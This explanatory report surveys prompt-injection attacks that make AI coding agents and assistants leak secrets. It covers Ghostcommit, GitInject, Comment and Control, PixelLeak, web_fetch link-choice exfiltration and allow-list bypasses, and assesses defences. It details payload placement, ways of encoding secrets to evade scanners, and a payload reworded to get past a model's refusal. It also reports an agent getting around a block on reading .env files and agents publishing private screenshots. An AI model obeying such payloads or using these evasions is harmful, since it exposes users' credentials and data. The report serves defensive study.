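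*Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) describes an early case involving Writer.com, a writing assistant that could answer questions about a company's private documents. Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in white text on a white web page. If a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant was to end it with an image whose address included 50 characters from the user's uploaded files. Writer restricted where images could come from with a content security policy, a list of permitted sources that the browser enforces. But the list included every address on CloudFront, a hosting service that the attacker could also use. The researchers reported the flaw on 29 November 2023, and Writer replied that it wasn't a security issue. By 18 December the flaw appeared to be fixed.

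Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* (2025) demonstrates a similar flaw in a coding agent. The payload was a comment in a source file, and the user only had to ask Amp to analyse that file. Because the secret wasn't in the context when the attack began, the comment contained instructions to search the project for sensitive values and then display an image with those values in its address. The search instruction was worded cryptically because the model had refused plainer requests to read and leak such information. The attack could expose the contents of the .env file. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, fixed the flaw soon after it received the report on 14 June 2025.

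The payload can also be in a picture. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes an attack on Comet, a Perplexity web browser whose built-in AI assistant can answer questions about screenshots. The screenshot contained instructions, in text too faint for a person to notice, to open the user's account page, find the email address there, and then open a URL on another site with that email address in it. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed it. The assistant opened the attacker's page itself, so restricting which images a chat window may display would not have stopped the leak.

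Companies usually respond to such attacks with an allow-list of destinations, but the failures Willison has collected show that a safe list is hard to write.

| Product | Date of Willison's post | What the product allowed | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Images from a domain whose registration had expired | Anyone could register the domain, and the researchers did |
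| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | Browser visits to a site for testing web requests | Anyone can create an address there and read what arrives |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | Images from the domain of Google Docs | Google Forms, on the same domain, saves data sent in an address |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Connections to Anthropic's own servers | With the attacker's key, the agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |
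| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox without approval | Opening the email loaded images from outside, with data in their addresses |

These rules controlled where the data went but not who could read it there. A trusted company may run a site where anyone can open an account and collect data. In the Copilot Cowork case, the data went first to the user's own inbox and leaked when the user opened the message.

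The Antigravity attack also bypassed a rule meant to protect secrets. Google's coding tool blocked its file-reading tools from opening files that a project excludes from version control, which typically include .env. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that those tools had failed and that a shell command might work instead.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with `web_fetch`, the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as ones the user had typed or a search had returned. It could not open an address it had composed itself, so it could not attach a secret to one. When Willison first examined the tool in September 2025, he thought this rule protected well against the common attacks. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around it.

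The tool also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that posed as a directory of user profiles and asked Claude to find the user's profile letter by letter. The first page had a separate link for each letter, and each link led to another page of links. When Claude chose the link for the first letter of the user's name, Paul's server recorded the choice. The site supplied every address, and the information left through Claude's choice of links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which were available to Claude from earlier conversations.

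A page with $k$ links can reveal at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information per choice, so a secret of $B$ bits takes at least

$$n = \frac{B}{\log_2 k}$$

choices. A five-letter name takes five choices from pages with 26 links. A random key of 40 letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, contains $40 \log_2 62 \approx 238$ bits and takes 40 choices from pages with 62 links. The method therefore suits short facts better than keys. A limit on the number of page visits would reduce the leak, although an attacker could respond by putting more links on each page. Anthropic said that it had already found the flaw internally. It has since stopped `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetches.

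The developer's sign-in page could also contain such an address. If the footer had specified a logo from the attacker's server, with a configuration value in the logo's address, her first preview of the page would have sent the value to that server, before she had reviewed or committed any code.

### Comments, logs and commits that the attacker can read

If the attacker can read what the agent writes, the secret doesn't need to be in an address. Many projects on GitHub run an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. They use GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called workflows, on a temporary machine. The agent typically answers in a comment. It needs a key to use the model and a token to post on GitHub, so the machine holds both while the agent reads a stranger's text.

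In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) demonstrated thefts from three such agents. He called the method "Comment and Control" because the instruction arrives and the secret leaves through GitHub itself. The name refers to command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct malware.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of each pull request directly into its prompt. Guan submitted a pull request whose title told the agent to list the machine's running programs and their environment variables. The agent reported the result as a security finding, in a comment that contained the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token. The same output appeared in the job's log, which few maintainers read, and an attacker could collect it there without leaving any sign in the discussion. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the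 command that lists running programs. Guan points out that other commands can read the same information from system files. He recommends listing what an agent may do instead, because a list of forbidden commands will always have gaps.

On Google's Gemini CLI Action, an issue title followed by a series of comments led the agent to publish the project's full Gemini key.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because it had three extra protections. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before uploading them, and allowed network connections only to approved sites. Guan hid his instruction in an HTML comment in an issue, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only a harmless request to debug something. Following the instruction, the agent listed the running programs and saved the list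 in encoded form. The list contained credentials because GitHub had cleaned the shell but not the programs that had started it. The scanner missed them because they were encoded. The network rules had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so they didn't stop the agent from adding the encoded file to a public pull request. Guan downloaded the file and recovered four credentials.

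GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue. It reopened the report after he showed from the agent's code that GitHub had intended to prevent such access, and described the problem as an architectural limitation. Guan gives no success rates. The attacks don't affect every project with an agent, because GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, a copy of the project in someone else's account. Some projects change this setting so that their agents can review outside contributions.

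In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on these agents more systematically. Their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, submits a malicious contribution, lets the real workflow run and checks what the agent did. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Some scenarios applied to several workflows, which made 23 combinations. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Ten of the 23 were attempts to steal credentials, and five of those succeeded.

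The thefts exposed the workflow's GitHub token and the project's Gemini key. In the Codex workflow, GitHub's standard step for downloading a project had saved the token in the project's Git settings, where the agent could read it. Gemini CLI removed the Gemini key from the environment of the commands it ran but kept it in its own process, where a command could retrieve it. In another scenario, Cline's agent posted a list of the owner's private repositories in a public issue.

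The researchers put instructions to steal credentials in the description of a pull request and in a convention file included in the pull request. The table shows how many of five runs leaked a credential. For the Gemini models, the credential compared is the Gemini key.

| Model | Instruction in the description | Instruction in a convention file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
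| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 5 |

Like the override file in the attack on Codex reviews, the convention file works because the harness loads it from the stranger's pull request as guidance. Isbarov and colleagues call this flaw structural. Training can teach a model to refuse an order in a description, but the harness will still load the convention file, and the model can't tell that the project's owner didn't write it. Providers can't stop loading such files, because the agent needs the project's real conventions.

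The model still makes a difference, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the convention files as well. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, did not, so a project can't count on its next model to solve the problem. The researchers tested only two convention-file attacks on most models, and they calculate that zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. To steal the Gemini key, they also had to change the workflow's trigger so that outside pull requests could reach the project's secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

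The thefts would have been easy to miss in a simulation. The researchers ran 69 test cases on GitHub, where 14 succeeded, and repeated them in three existing benchmarks that imitate an agent's tools. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed them all. In a simulation, an agent can obey the payload and look for the saved token, but there is no token to find, so the benchmark records a failed attack. Another eight attacks succeeded in AgentDojo but failed on GitHub because of its real restrictions. For example, GitHub's sandbox blocked attempts to send data straight to an outside server, so the data had to leave through the public comment.

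Isbarov and colleagues repeated the attack with a CLAUDE.md file on workflows they wrote for GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code. The token leaked in all five runs on each site. When they put the same instruction in the description, it failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't rank a project's guidance above the description, but did not confirm this.

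They also tried defences against the nine scenarios that use pull requests. A one-line setting that stops GitHub from saving its token blocked three of the nine, and the agents still completed all five ordinary review tasks, but it did not protect the Gemini key. Removing the agents' access to shell commands blocked all the credential thefts, but they could no longer complete one review task that needed the shell. Stopping the agents from merging code on their own blocked none of the nine, since a comment is enough to leak a token or mislead a reviewer.

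### Screenshots published without an attacker

Agents also publish private material without being attacked. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations (343 according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*).

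In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to change how a program looked and show reviewers the result. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in the browser, but not through its command-line tool, which agents use. Images stored in the private repository would not display in the pull request either, because GitHub fetches them without logging in. Some agents therefore created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

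Glow reproduced this by asking Claude Code, running on Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private version of Minesweeper. The reasoning Glow quotes is about how to make the pictures visible to reviewers and doesn't mention that everyone else would see them too.

At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the published screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. A financial firm exposed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features months from release. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would not have found them. About a third of the organisations had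 developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

PixelLeak meets two of Willison's three conditions, private data and a way to send it out, but it involved no untrusted content. His conditions describe theft, and an agent can disclose a secret without all three. A filter that examines inputs for hidden instructions would have found nothing, because the developers' requests were genuine and harmless. Anyone who wanted these screenshots had to find them first, whereas an attacker who injects an instruction can choose the secret and knows where to collect it. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that Glow has not said whether outsiders took any images, or how it found and counted them.

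The best remedy may be to give agents a safe way to attach images. According to Mynavi News, GitHub added image attachments to its command-line tool on 1 September, and coding agents can use them. Older versions lack the option, and it doesn't work on the edition of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Glow, which sells security software for employees' computers, recommends that security teams configure agents so that they can't work unattended. Requiring approval before an agent creates a public repository would probably have stopped many of these leaks, provided that the developer read the request.

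Keys also leak through carelessness. GitGuardian's yearly count of secrets exposed on GitHub rose to more than 29 million in 2025, according to TechRadar. Over 24,000 of them involved the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Its documentation often recommends putting credentials in configuration files. Nakibly and Babo found only 19 hidden attempts to steal secrets on GitHub. The two counts measure different things, and most of GitGuardian's secrets may be unrelated to agents. Still, there is much more evidence of careless disclosure than of theft by injection.

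### What scanners and output checks can find

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many services make this easier by starting their keys with a fixed prefix. For example, some GitHub tokens start with `ghs_`, so a scanner can search for those characters followed by letters and digits.

Base64, the encoding in Guan's attack on Copilot, hides this shape. Programmers normally use it to send arbitrary data as plain text. It writes each group of three bytes (24 bits) as four characters of six bits each, so the letters `ghs` become `Z2hz`. A scanner could search for `Z2hz` too, but the encoded form depends on whether the token starts at the first, second or third byte of a group, so each prefix has three encoded forms. An attacker can also have the text encoded twice, reversed or split over several lines. In the Ghostcommit attack, the agents wrote the secrets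 as integers. An attacker needs only one trick that the scanner's developers did not anticipate, and can often test it in advance.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to ask for an encoding. The GitHub token that Isbarov and colleagues found in the project's Git settings was already in base64, so an agent that copied the setting word for word would presumably get it past a scanner that looks only for the token's prefix.

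Many secrets have no fixed format. A database password can be whatever its owner chose. The name, city and employer that Paul obtained from Claude look like ordinary words, and in PixelLeak the private data was in pictures, which a text scanner can't read. OCR could extract the words from a screenshot, but a scanner that looks for keys would still let a customer's invoice through.

A check on the agent's output can work better if the harness knows which values to protect. It can decode common encodings, compare everything the agent writes with the values in the .env file, and block any match, whatever its format. It would catch the plain password in the sign-in page's comment. It could miss a password that the agent disguises in an unusual way or outputs one letter at a time, and it can't protect private records that nobody has listed.

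Another option is to check whether the output suits the task. Copilot's encoded file was 158 kilobytes, which is odd for a debugging request. A rule that holds back large, unexpected files for human review would have caught it, whatever the encoding. Such rules also raise false alarms, because projects contain fonts, icons and checksums that look like random text. They would miss the comment in the sign-in page, which is far too small to trigger them.

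A check helps only if it runs before an outsider can read the output. If a chat window loads images while the model is still writing, a scan of the finished answer comes too late. A scan that runs after a commit is public is also too late, since someone may already have copied the commit. Glow advises companies to remove exposed images everywhere and to replace any credentials in them. Replacing a stolen password makes it useless, but it doesn't protect other exposed data, such as the utility company's billing records that were online.

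## Ghostcommit, an image that made coding agents write secrets into source code

Ghostcommit is an attack in which a picture in a project folder leads a coding agent to copy the project's passwords into new source code. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on 11 July 2026 as a proof of concept and published their test files with a decoder. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes them as saying the attack works because "nobody looks at images."

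### A harmless rule and a picture

When the researchers put a plain-text instruction to leak the .env file into a pull request, two AI services that review proposed code changes flagged it as a serious problem before anyone merged it. The services were CodeRabbit and Bugbot, the latter from the makers of the coding agent Cursor. To get past both, the researchers split the instruction between a convention file and an image, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

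The convention file, AGENTS.md, contained a rule that agents should derive a "build constant" from an image in the project's documentation folder. A build constant is a fixed value, such as a version number, that developers store in a program when they build it. The rule didn't mention passwords. The rest of the procedure was in the image, written in ordinary text. The agent was to read .env one byte at a time, write each byte as a number and put the list of numbers into the new code. Before committing the numbers, it was to check that they decoded correctly, because a copying error would make a key useless.

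According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code review software, the pull request also included an invented report on a past incident and about 50 lines of code for a fake check of provenance (where a piece of software came from). Without these, a reviewer might have wondered why the project needed a constant that none of its code used.

Neither reviewer flagged the payload when it was in the image. Review tools mostly work from the diff, the list of lines that a pull request adds or removes. An image has no lines, so the diff only records that a binary file has changed. CodeRabbit's default settings exclude PNG files, and Bugbot returned no findings. The researchers then added the words "malicious prompt injection" and an explicit instruction to read .env to the image, and both reviewers still passed it.

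A model that had read those words would have been very unlikely to miss them, so the reviewers evidently never read the image. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model that does read the image can recognise such a payload. The next section covers a scanner ASSET built that reads both images and text.

Anyone who opened the image could read the instructions, so the attack was not steganography, which means hiding a message inside other data. Some coverage calls it that, and DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a French summary, describes the instructions as invisible. The mistake matters for defence because a tool that searches for hidden data in the pixels would find nothing, while OCR or a quick look would reveal the whole procedure.

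DCOD is also wrong that the AI assistant carries out the instructions during code review. The reviewers only missed the payload, which a different program, the developer's coding agent, carried out later.

After a maintainer merges the pull request, nothing happens until a developer asks her agent for something ordinary, such as a module that tracks tokens. The agent reads AGENTS.md at the start of the session, opens the image, reads .env and writes the module. The new code has a long list of numbers near the top, with a name that suggests provenance data. The module is what the developer asked for, so she may well commit it. If the project is public, the attacker can download the file and turn the numbers back into text.

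In the sign-in page example, the developer attached the mock-up herself and could have noticed the footer. A Ghostcommit image instead reaches the agent as a tool result and doesn't appear in the conversation. Instructions in tool results have low priority, but Ghostcommit compensates with the rule in AGENTS.md that directs the agent to the image.

### Secrets written as numbers

In ASCII, the standard code for unaccented English letters and common symbols, a capital K is number 75 and an equals sign is number 61. Suppose a .env file contained only this invented line:

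`KEY=7`

The agent would write it into the code as

`(75, 69, 89, 61, 55)`

Anyone who recognizes the numbers as ASCII codes can decode them with a table, but the encoding only has to get past people and programs that aren't looking for text.

In one run, Cursor with Claude Sonnet produced 311 numbers on the first attempt, one for each byte of the .env file. Antipov (2026), in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, reports that they decoded to an exact copy of the file, which held keys, database addresses and cloud credentials.

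Secret scanners missed the list because ordinary scanning rules don't look for secrets written as numbers. The GitHub prefix `ghs_`, for example, becomes 103, 104, 115, 95. The base64 encoding in Guan's attack on Copilot also hides the prefix, but some scanners flag the long string of apparently random characters it produces. A list of small whole numbers looks more like a colour table or test data.

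A scanner could look for this encoding specifically. Printable ASCII characters have codes from 32 to 126, and a line break has the code 10, so encoded English text uses only 96 of the 256 values that a byte can take. If 311 bytes were random, the probability that all of them would fall among those 96 values is

$$\left(\frac{96}{256}\right)^{311} < 10^{-132}.$$

A rule that flags long lists of such numbers would therefore almost never raise a false alarm on random data, although some projects store harmless text in this form. An attacker who knew about the rule could avoid it by adding 100 to every number. Hyrax suggests flagging any long list of integers near a build constant, whether or not it decodes to text, and says its own product does this. That approach would be harder to avoid but would raise more false alarms.

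### Results by harness and model

Cyber Security News reports that the researchers tested eleven combinations of harness and model, but names only ten. A dash in the table marks a combination the article does not report.

| Model | Cursor | Antigravity | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Leaked | Leaked | Refused |
| Claude Opus | – | Wrote the secret, then deleted it | Did not leak |
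| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Leaked | – | – |
| Composer-2 (Cursor's own model) | Leaked | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Leaked | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | Leaked | – |

Sonnet was version 4.6 in Cursor and Claude Code, and Opus was version 4.7 in Claude Code. Cyber Security News doesn't give the version of either model in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antipov writes that Claude Code refused with the same models that had leaked secrets elsewhere, and he includes Gemini and GPT-5.5 among them. Cyber Security News lists only Anthropic's models under Claude Code, which is more plausible because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product.

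Hyrax adds that Cursor and Antigravity leaked in all of "ten runs each" with Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. It doesn't specify whether this means ten runs for each harness or for each combination of harness and model. If each combination had ten runs, including those with Claude Code, then a combination with a true leak rate of $p$ would leak in all ten with probability $p^{10}$ and in none with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. The first probability is below 5% only when $p$ is under about 0.74, and the second only when $p$ is over about 0.26. So ten runs cannot rule out that Cursor resists the attack a quarter of the time, or that Claude Code leaks a quarter of the time.

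Even so, ten runs per harness are enough to show that the harnesses differ. If the harness made no difference, the probability that all ten of Sonnet's leaks in 20 runs would occur in Cursor is 1 in 184,756.

The larger limitation is that repeated runs of one attack show only how reliably that attack works. Another image, project or request might give different results. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of Codex, for example, the success rate varied with the kind of task.

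### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded the harness affected the outcome more than the model did. DCOD says that resistance doesn't depend on the model at all.

The main evidence for the researchers' conclusion is the row for Sonnet. The same model leaked the file in two harnesses and refused in a third, so its weights alone did not decide the outcome. A company that has tested Sonnet in Claude Code can't assume that its developers are equally safe using Sonnet in Cursor.

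The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness caused the different results. Harnesses have different system prompts. They may also give AGENTS.md different priority, shrink images to different sizes, or allow the model more or less reasoning before it acts. Some restrict access to files such as .env or ask the user before opening them. The researchers compared complete products, so all of these parts changed at once. Separating their effects would require changing one part at a time, for example by running Sonnet in Cursor with Claude Code's system prompt.

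According to Malwarebytes, Sonnet in Claude Code read the convention and refused to follow it because exfiltrating secrets was inappropriate. AGENTS.md didn't mention any secrets, so Sonnet had probably read the picture as well. If so, Claude Code didn't keep the payload from the model, and the model itself refused the instruction, perhaps because of something in Claude Code's system prompt.

DCOD's statement that Claude Code blocks the leak is therefore misleading. A fixed rule that stops an agent from opening .env works no matter how persuasive the payload is, whereas a refusal depends on how the model responds to the payload's wording. Neither Malwarebytes nor Cyber Security News reports an attempt to reword the payload for Claude Code, so it is unknown how well Claude Code would resist an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the defence it faces.

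Training may also make a model's behavior depend on the harness. Cursor trains its Composer models in the same harness its customers use. If Anthropic does something similar with Claude Code, Sonnet's caution there may come partly from training that carries over poorly to other products. The result would then depend on the combination of model and harness, and it would make little sense to ask which mattered more.

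The table also has too many gaps to show which of the two influences is stronger in general. Only Sonnet ran in all three harnesses, and Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models. Every model leaked in Cursor, so the results there can't show whether some models are more resistant than others. A weaker payload might have worked on only some of them.

The Opus result is direct evidence that the model affects whether secrets leak. Three other models leaked the file in the same harness, Antigravity. Opus wrote the numbers into the code too, but it recognised the pattern as social engineering (manipulation that relies on trust) and deleted the numbers before finishing.

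Deleting the numbers protects the secret only if nothing has copied them first. A harness that commits after every edit would keep them in the project's history, where an attacker could find them. Opus should therefore not count as fully safe in Antigravity, even though the finished code contained no secret.

The accounts disagree about what Opus did in Claude Code. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) says Claude Code explicitly refused with every model, while Cyber Security News says Opus never engaged with the convention. If Cyber Security News is right, Opus's result is weaker evidence of safety than Sonnet's refusal. An agent that happens to pass over a rule in AGENTS.md may follow it in another session, and a project's maintainers need agents to follow their genuine rules.

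Other experiments found large differences between models in the same harness. The convention-file attack that Isbarov and colleagues ran on Anthropic's agent worked in every run with Haiku 4.5 and in none with Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that refused Ghostcommit in Claude Code, so its refusal of one convention-file attack did not mean it would refuse another. These differences are compatible with the researchers' view that the worst weaknesses are structural. The harness determines what a model can read and do, but a model that resists a payload can still prevent a leak that the harness would have allowed.

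Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that placed instructions throughout the source code of a software library. When a user asked Claude Code to check the library for security problems, the instructions led it to run the attacker's code. The attack also worked with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. It required Claude Code's "auto-mode" or the equivalent in Codex. A developer who switches from Cursor to Claude Code would avoid Ghostcommit, as far as anyone has shown, but not prompt injection in general.

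### How many pull requests nobody reviews

To find out how easily an attacker could get the files into a project, the researchers examined 6,480 pull requests from the 300 most active public repositories over 90 days. Of the merged pull requests, 73% had no substantive review by a person and no review by a bot.

This high figure covers only merged pull requests and leaves out those that maintainers rejected, so it isn't the probability that a stranger's pull request would get in. In busy projects, many pull requests come from the project's own members, who may be allowed to merge their work unchecked, or from software that updates version numbers. Outsiders' contributions probably receive more attention. The survey did not measure how maintainers treat pull requests that combine an image with a change to AGENTS.md, so Hyrax overstates the evidence when it calls an unreviewed pull request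 of this kind typical.

In the 73%, there was no bot review either, although NSFOCUS presents AI reviewers as filling the gap that the survey found. If a project merges a pull request without any review, the plain-text version would get in as easily as the image. The image helps the attacker in projects where a bot or a person checks the text. It may also help after the merge, since a maintainer who later reads AGENTS.md will find nothing about passwords in it.

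### What a theft outside the laboratory would need

The attack on the online shop would work only if somebody first merged the pull request. NVIDIA describes another way to change AGENTS.md, in which a malicious software library rewrites the file while the developer builds the project. That would avoid the pull request review, but the attacker would first have to get the library into the project.

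The developer would then have to use an agent that loads AGENTS.md, can open images and follows the instruction. She would also have to keep a .env file with real passwords on the same machine. Projects usually keep this file out of version control, so a fresh copy of the shop's code wouldn't include it. An agent that works on a temporary machine may find no .env file, or one with only test values. If the harness asked for permission before opening the file, she might wonder why a new module needed her passwords.

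The code provides the way out, one of the previous section's three conditions for a theft, only if the attacker can read it. For that to happen, the developer would have to overlook several hundred unexplained integers and commit them to a public repository, or to a private one that the attacker can open.

Any one of these steps can fail, but the attacker doesn't have to succeed on a particular day. The image and the rule stay in the project until somebody removes them, and every session in which a developer runs an agent is another opportunity. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each session had a 2% chance of leaking the file. Over 50 independent sessions, the chance of at least one leak would be

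$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

Antipov reports that ASSET notified the vendors of the affected tools before publishing, but ThreatCluster's *Ghostcommit Attack Exploits AI Reviewers to Steal Secrets* dates the notification to 12 July, a day after publication. Antipov, Malwarebytes and Hyrax don't mention any vendor reply, fix, independent replication or real theft by this method. They all wrote within about two weeks of the disclosure, so they don't cover what has happened since.

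Hyrax notes that Ghostcommit has no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and expects it never to get one because no single product is at fault. Vendors have still accepted responsibility for similar leaks. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Google paid Guan's team $1,337 and GitHub paid $500 for the text-based thefts covered in the previous section. CodeRabbit could also act alone and stop excluding PNG files by default, although its reviewer would then have to process every image in a pull request.

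DeepKeep's InkJect is the closest parallel from another team. Like Ghostcommit, it uses an image in a repository to change the code that a model writes, but it planted a login rather than stealing an existing secret, so it isn't a replication. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) covered InkJect on 2 July, nine days before ASSET's disclosure, which casts doubt on NSFOCUS's description of Ghostcommit as the first practical attack to combine images with the software supply chain. DeepKeep lists Sonnet 4.6 among the vulnerable models, but IT-Online doesn't name the harness used, so the result can't be compared directly with Sonnet's refusal in Claude Code.

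## Inspecting and cleaning inputs before the model reads them

Before a model reads a file, software can clean it or inspect it. Cleaning makes the same change to every file, such as deleting all hidden comments. It raises no false alarms because it doesn't try to identify attacks, but it also deletes material that people wanted to keep. Inspection blocks only files that look like attacks, so most ordinary files pass through unchanged, but it sometimes blocks a harmless file or misses an attack.

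The table lists the main methods in roughly the order the designer's mock-up would go through them before reaching the coding agent.

| Method | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing file types | Any payload in a file that the task doesn't need | Payloads in the files that the task does need |
| Deleting metadata and hidden text | HTML comments, invisible Unicode, captions | Words drawn in the picture |
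| Fixing the image size and showing a preview | Text that appears only after resizing | Faint text, and any image that nobody looks at |
| OCR and a text classifier | Clear, level text with a recognisable command | Skewed or faint text, picture puzzles, harmless-sounding rules |
| A second vision-language model | Most text that the agent could read, possibly picture puzzles | Text that the agent reads better than the inspector does |
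| Masking visual tokens inside the model | Computed pixel changes | Probably ordinary written instructions |

### Refusing files and deleting hidden text

The simplest defence is to keep a file away from the model. An agent that corrects spelling in a project's documentation doesn't need to open pictures, so its harness could refuse them. Ghostcommit would then have failed when the agent tried to open the image.

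The refusal has to cover every program that reads the project. CodeRabbit skipped the Ghostcommit picture, but the coding agent still opened it later. Hyrax recommends an image-capable check of any file an agent is known to read at startup. For Ghostcommit, the check would also have to follow references in those files, because the agent loaded AGENTS.md at startup and opened the image afterward.

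The agent needs the mock-up to build the page, but the developer can limit which file formats she accepts. PDF files and SVG drawings (pictures stored as text commands) can contain text that isn't visible when the file is displayed. Converting them to a plain PNG leaves only the pixels. Saving a new copy can also remove captions and other metadata, provided the software doesn't carry them over. Neither step removes the footer line, because it is part of the picture.

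Hidden text in Markdown is easy to find because it depends on a few known tricks. Nakibly and Babo wrote a detector that extracts HTML comments from issues and pull requests but ignores those inside code blocks, which GitHub displays. In READMEs, it also looks for invisible Unicode, hidden styling and mathematical formulas in white letters. It doesn't use a model, and it processed about 4,300 items per second on a laptop-class machine.

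In the replay of the 43 attacks from GitHub, deleting the comments stopped every attack that still worked. This was bound to happen because the payloads were in the comments, but it means a few lines of code would have stopped these attacks.

Deleting all hidden comments would stop a project's own agents from using them to coordinate. A reasonable compromise is for the harness to delete comments only from text written by outsiders, which would also stop a stranger from forging one of the agents' notes.

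### One picture for the scanner, the user and the model

Trail of Bits recommends that applications limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images, because shrinking an image can reveal a payload. The firm advises against relying on a shrinking method that is harder to exploit, since the attack isn't restricted to the three common methods. If an application has to transform an image, Trail of Bits says it should show the user the exact result, even in command-line tools.

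A preview would have exposed the attack on Gemini CLI. It would help less with the sign-in page, because the footer is as small and grey in the preview as in the original. It also doesn't help when the agent opens an image on its own, unless the harness pauses until someone looks at the preview.

An automatic scanner needs the exact picture that the model receives, for the same reason that the user does. If the scanner examines the mock-up at its full width of 1,920 pixels and the application then shrinks it for the model, a payload designed to appear after shrinking won't be in the version it scanned.

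The opposite mismatch is just as bad. To save time, the scanner might work on a copy 640 pixels wide, a third of the original width. Footer text 14 pixels high then shrinks to less than 5 pixels, well below the 8 to 10 pixels that the models in Cisco's tests needed to read text reliably. The scanner finds nothing, but the agent receives the full-size picture and reads the footer easily.

Programs can differ in how they handle transparency as well as size. White letters on a transparent PNG background disappear if a program fills the background with white, but stand out if it uses black. It is safest for the harness to make all such changes once, save the result as a plain image, and give that same file to the scanner, the preview and the model. The saved image also has to be small enough that the model's provider doesn't shrink it again.

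### Reading the picture with OCR

Once a scanner has the right picture, it can extract the words with OCR and pass them to a text classifier, a program that estimates whether a passage contains an injection. This allows existing text filters to check images. The method fails if the OCR software can't read the words, the classifier misjudges them, or the attack doesn't use words.

Traditional OCR software can miss skewed text that a vision-language model can read. The software looks for level rows of characters, cuts each row into letters and identifies them one by one. It can often straighten a crooked page, but a single slanted line on an otherwise level page may not fit any row. A vision-language model doesn't have to find rows first, and it has usually been trained on photographs of signs and labels at many angles.

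This would explain DeepKeep's report that models could read skewed text that OCR-based scanners missed. The gap varies by model. In Cisco's tests, tilting the text weakened the attack on most models but barely affected GPT-4o.

The defender can run OCR on several rotated copies. Seven copies cover the range from 45 degrees one way to 45 degrees the other in steps of 15. But each copy is another chance for a false alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be

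$$1 - 0.99^7 \approx 6.8\%.$$

The copies show the same picture, so their errors would overlap and the true figure would be lower.

Faint text needs a different adjustment. In one of Nagaraja and colleagues' photographs, the letters were lighter than the background by about 20 steps out of 255. Multiplying each pixel's difference from its surroundings by five would make that 100 steps, which OCR can read much more easily. But it would also exaggerate wood grain, foliage and compression marks, some of which OCR will mistake for letters.

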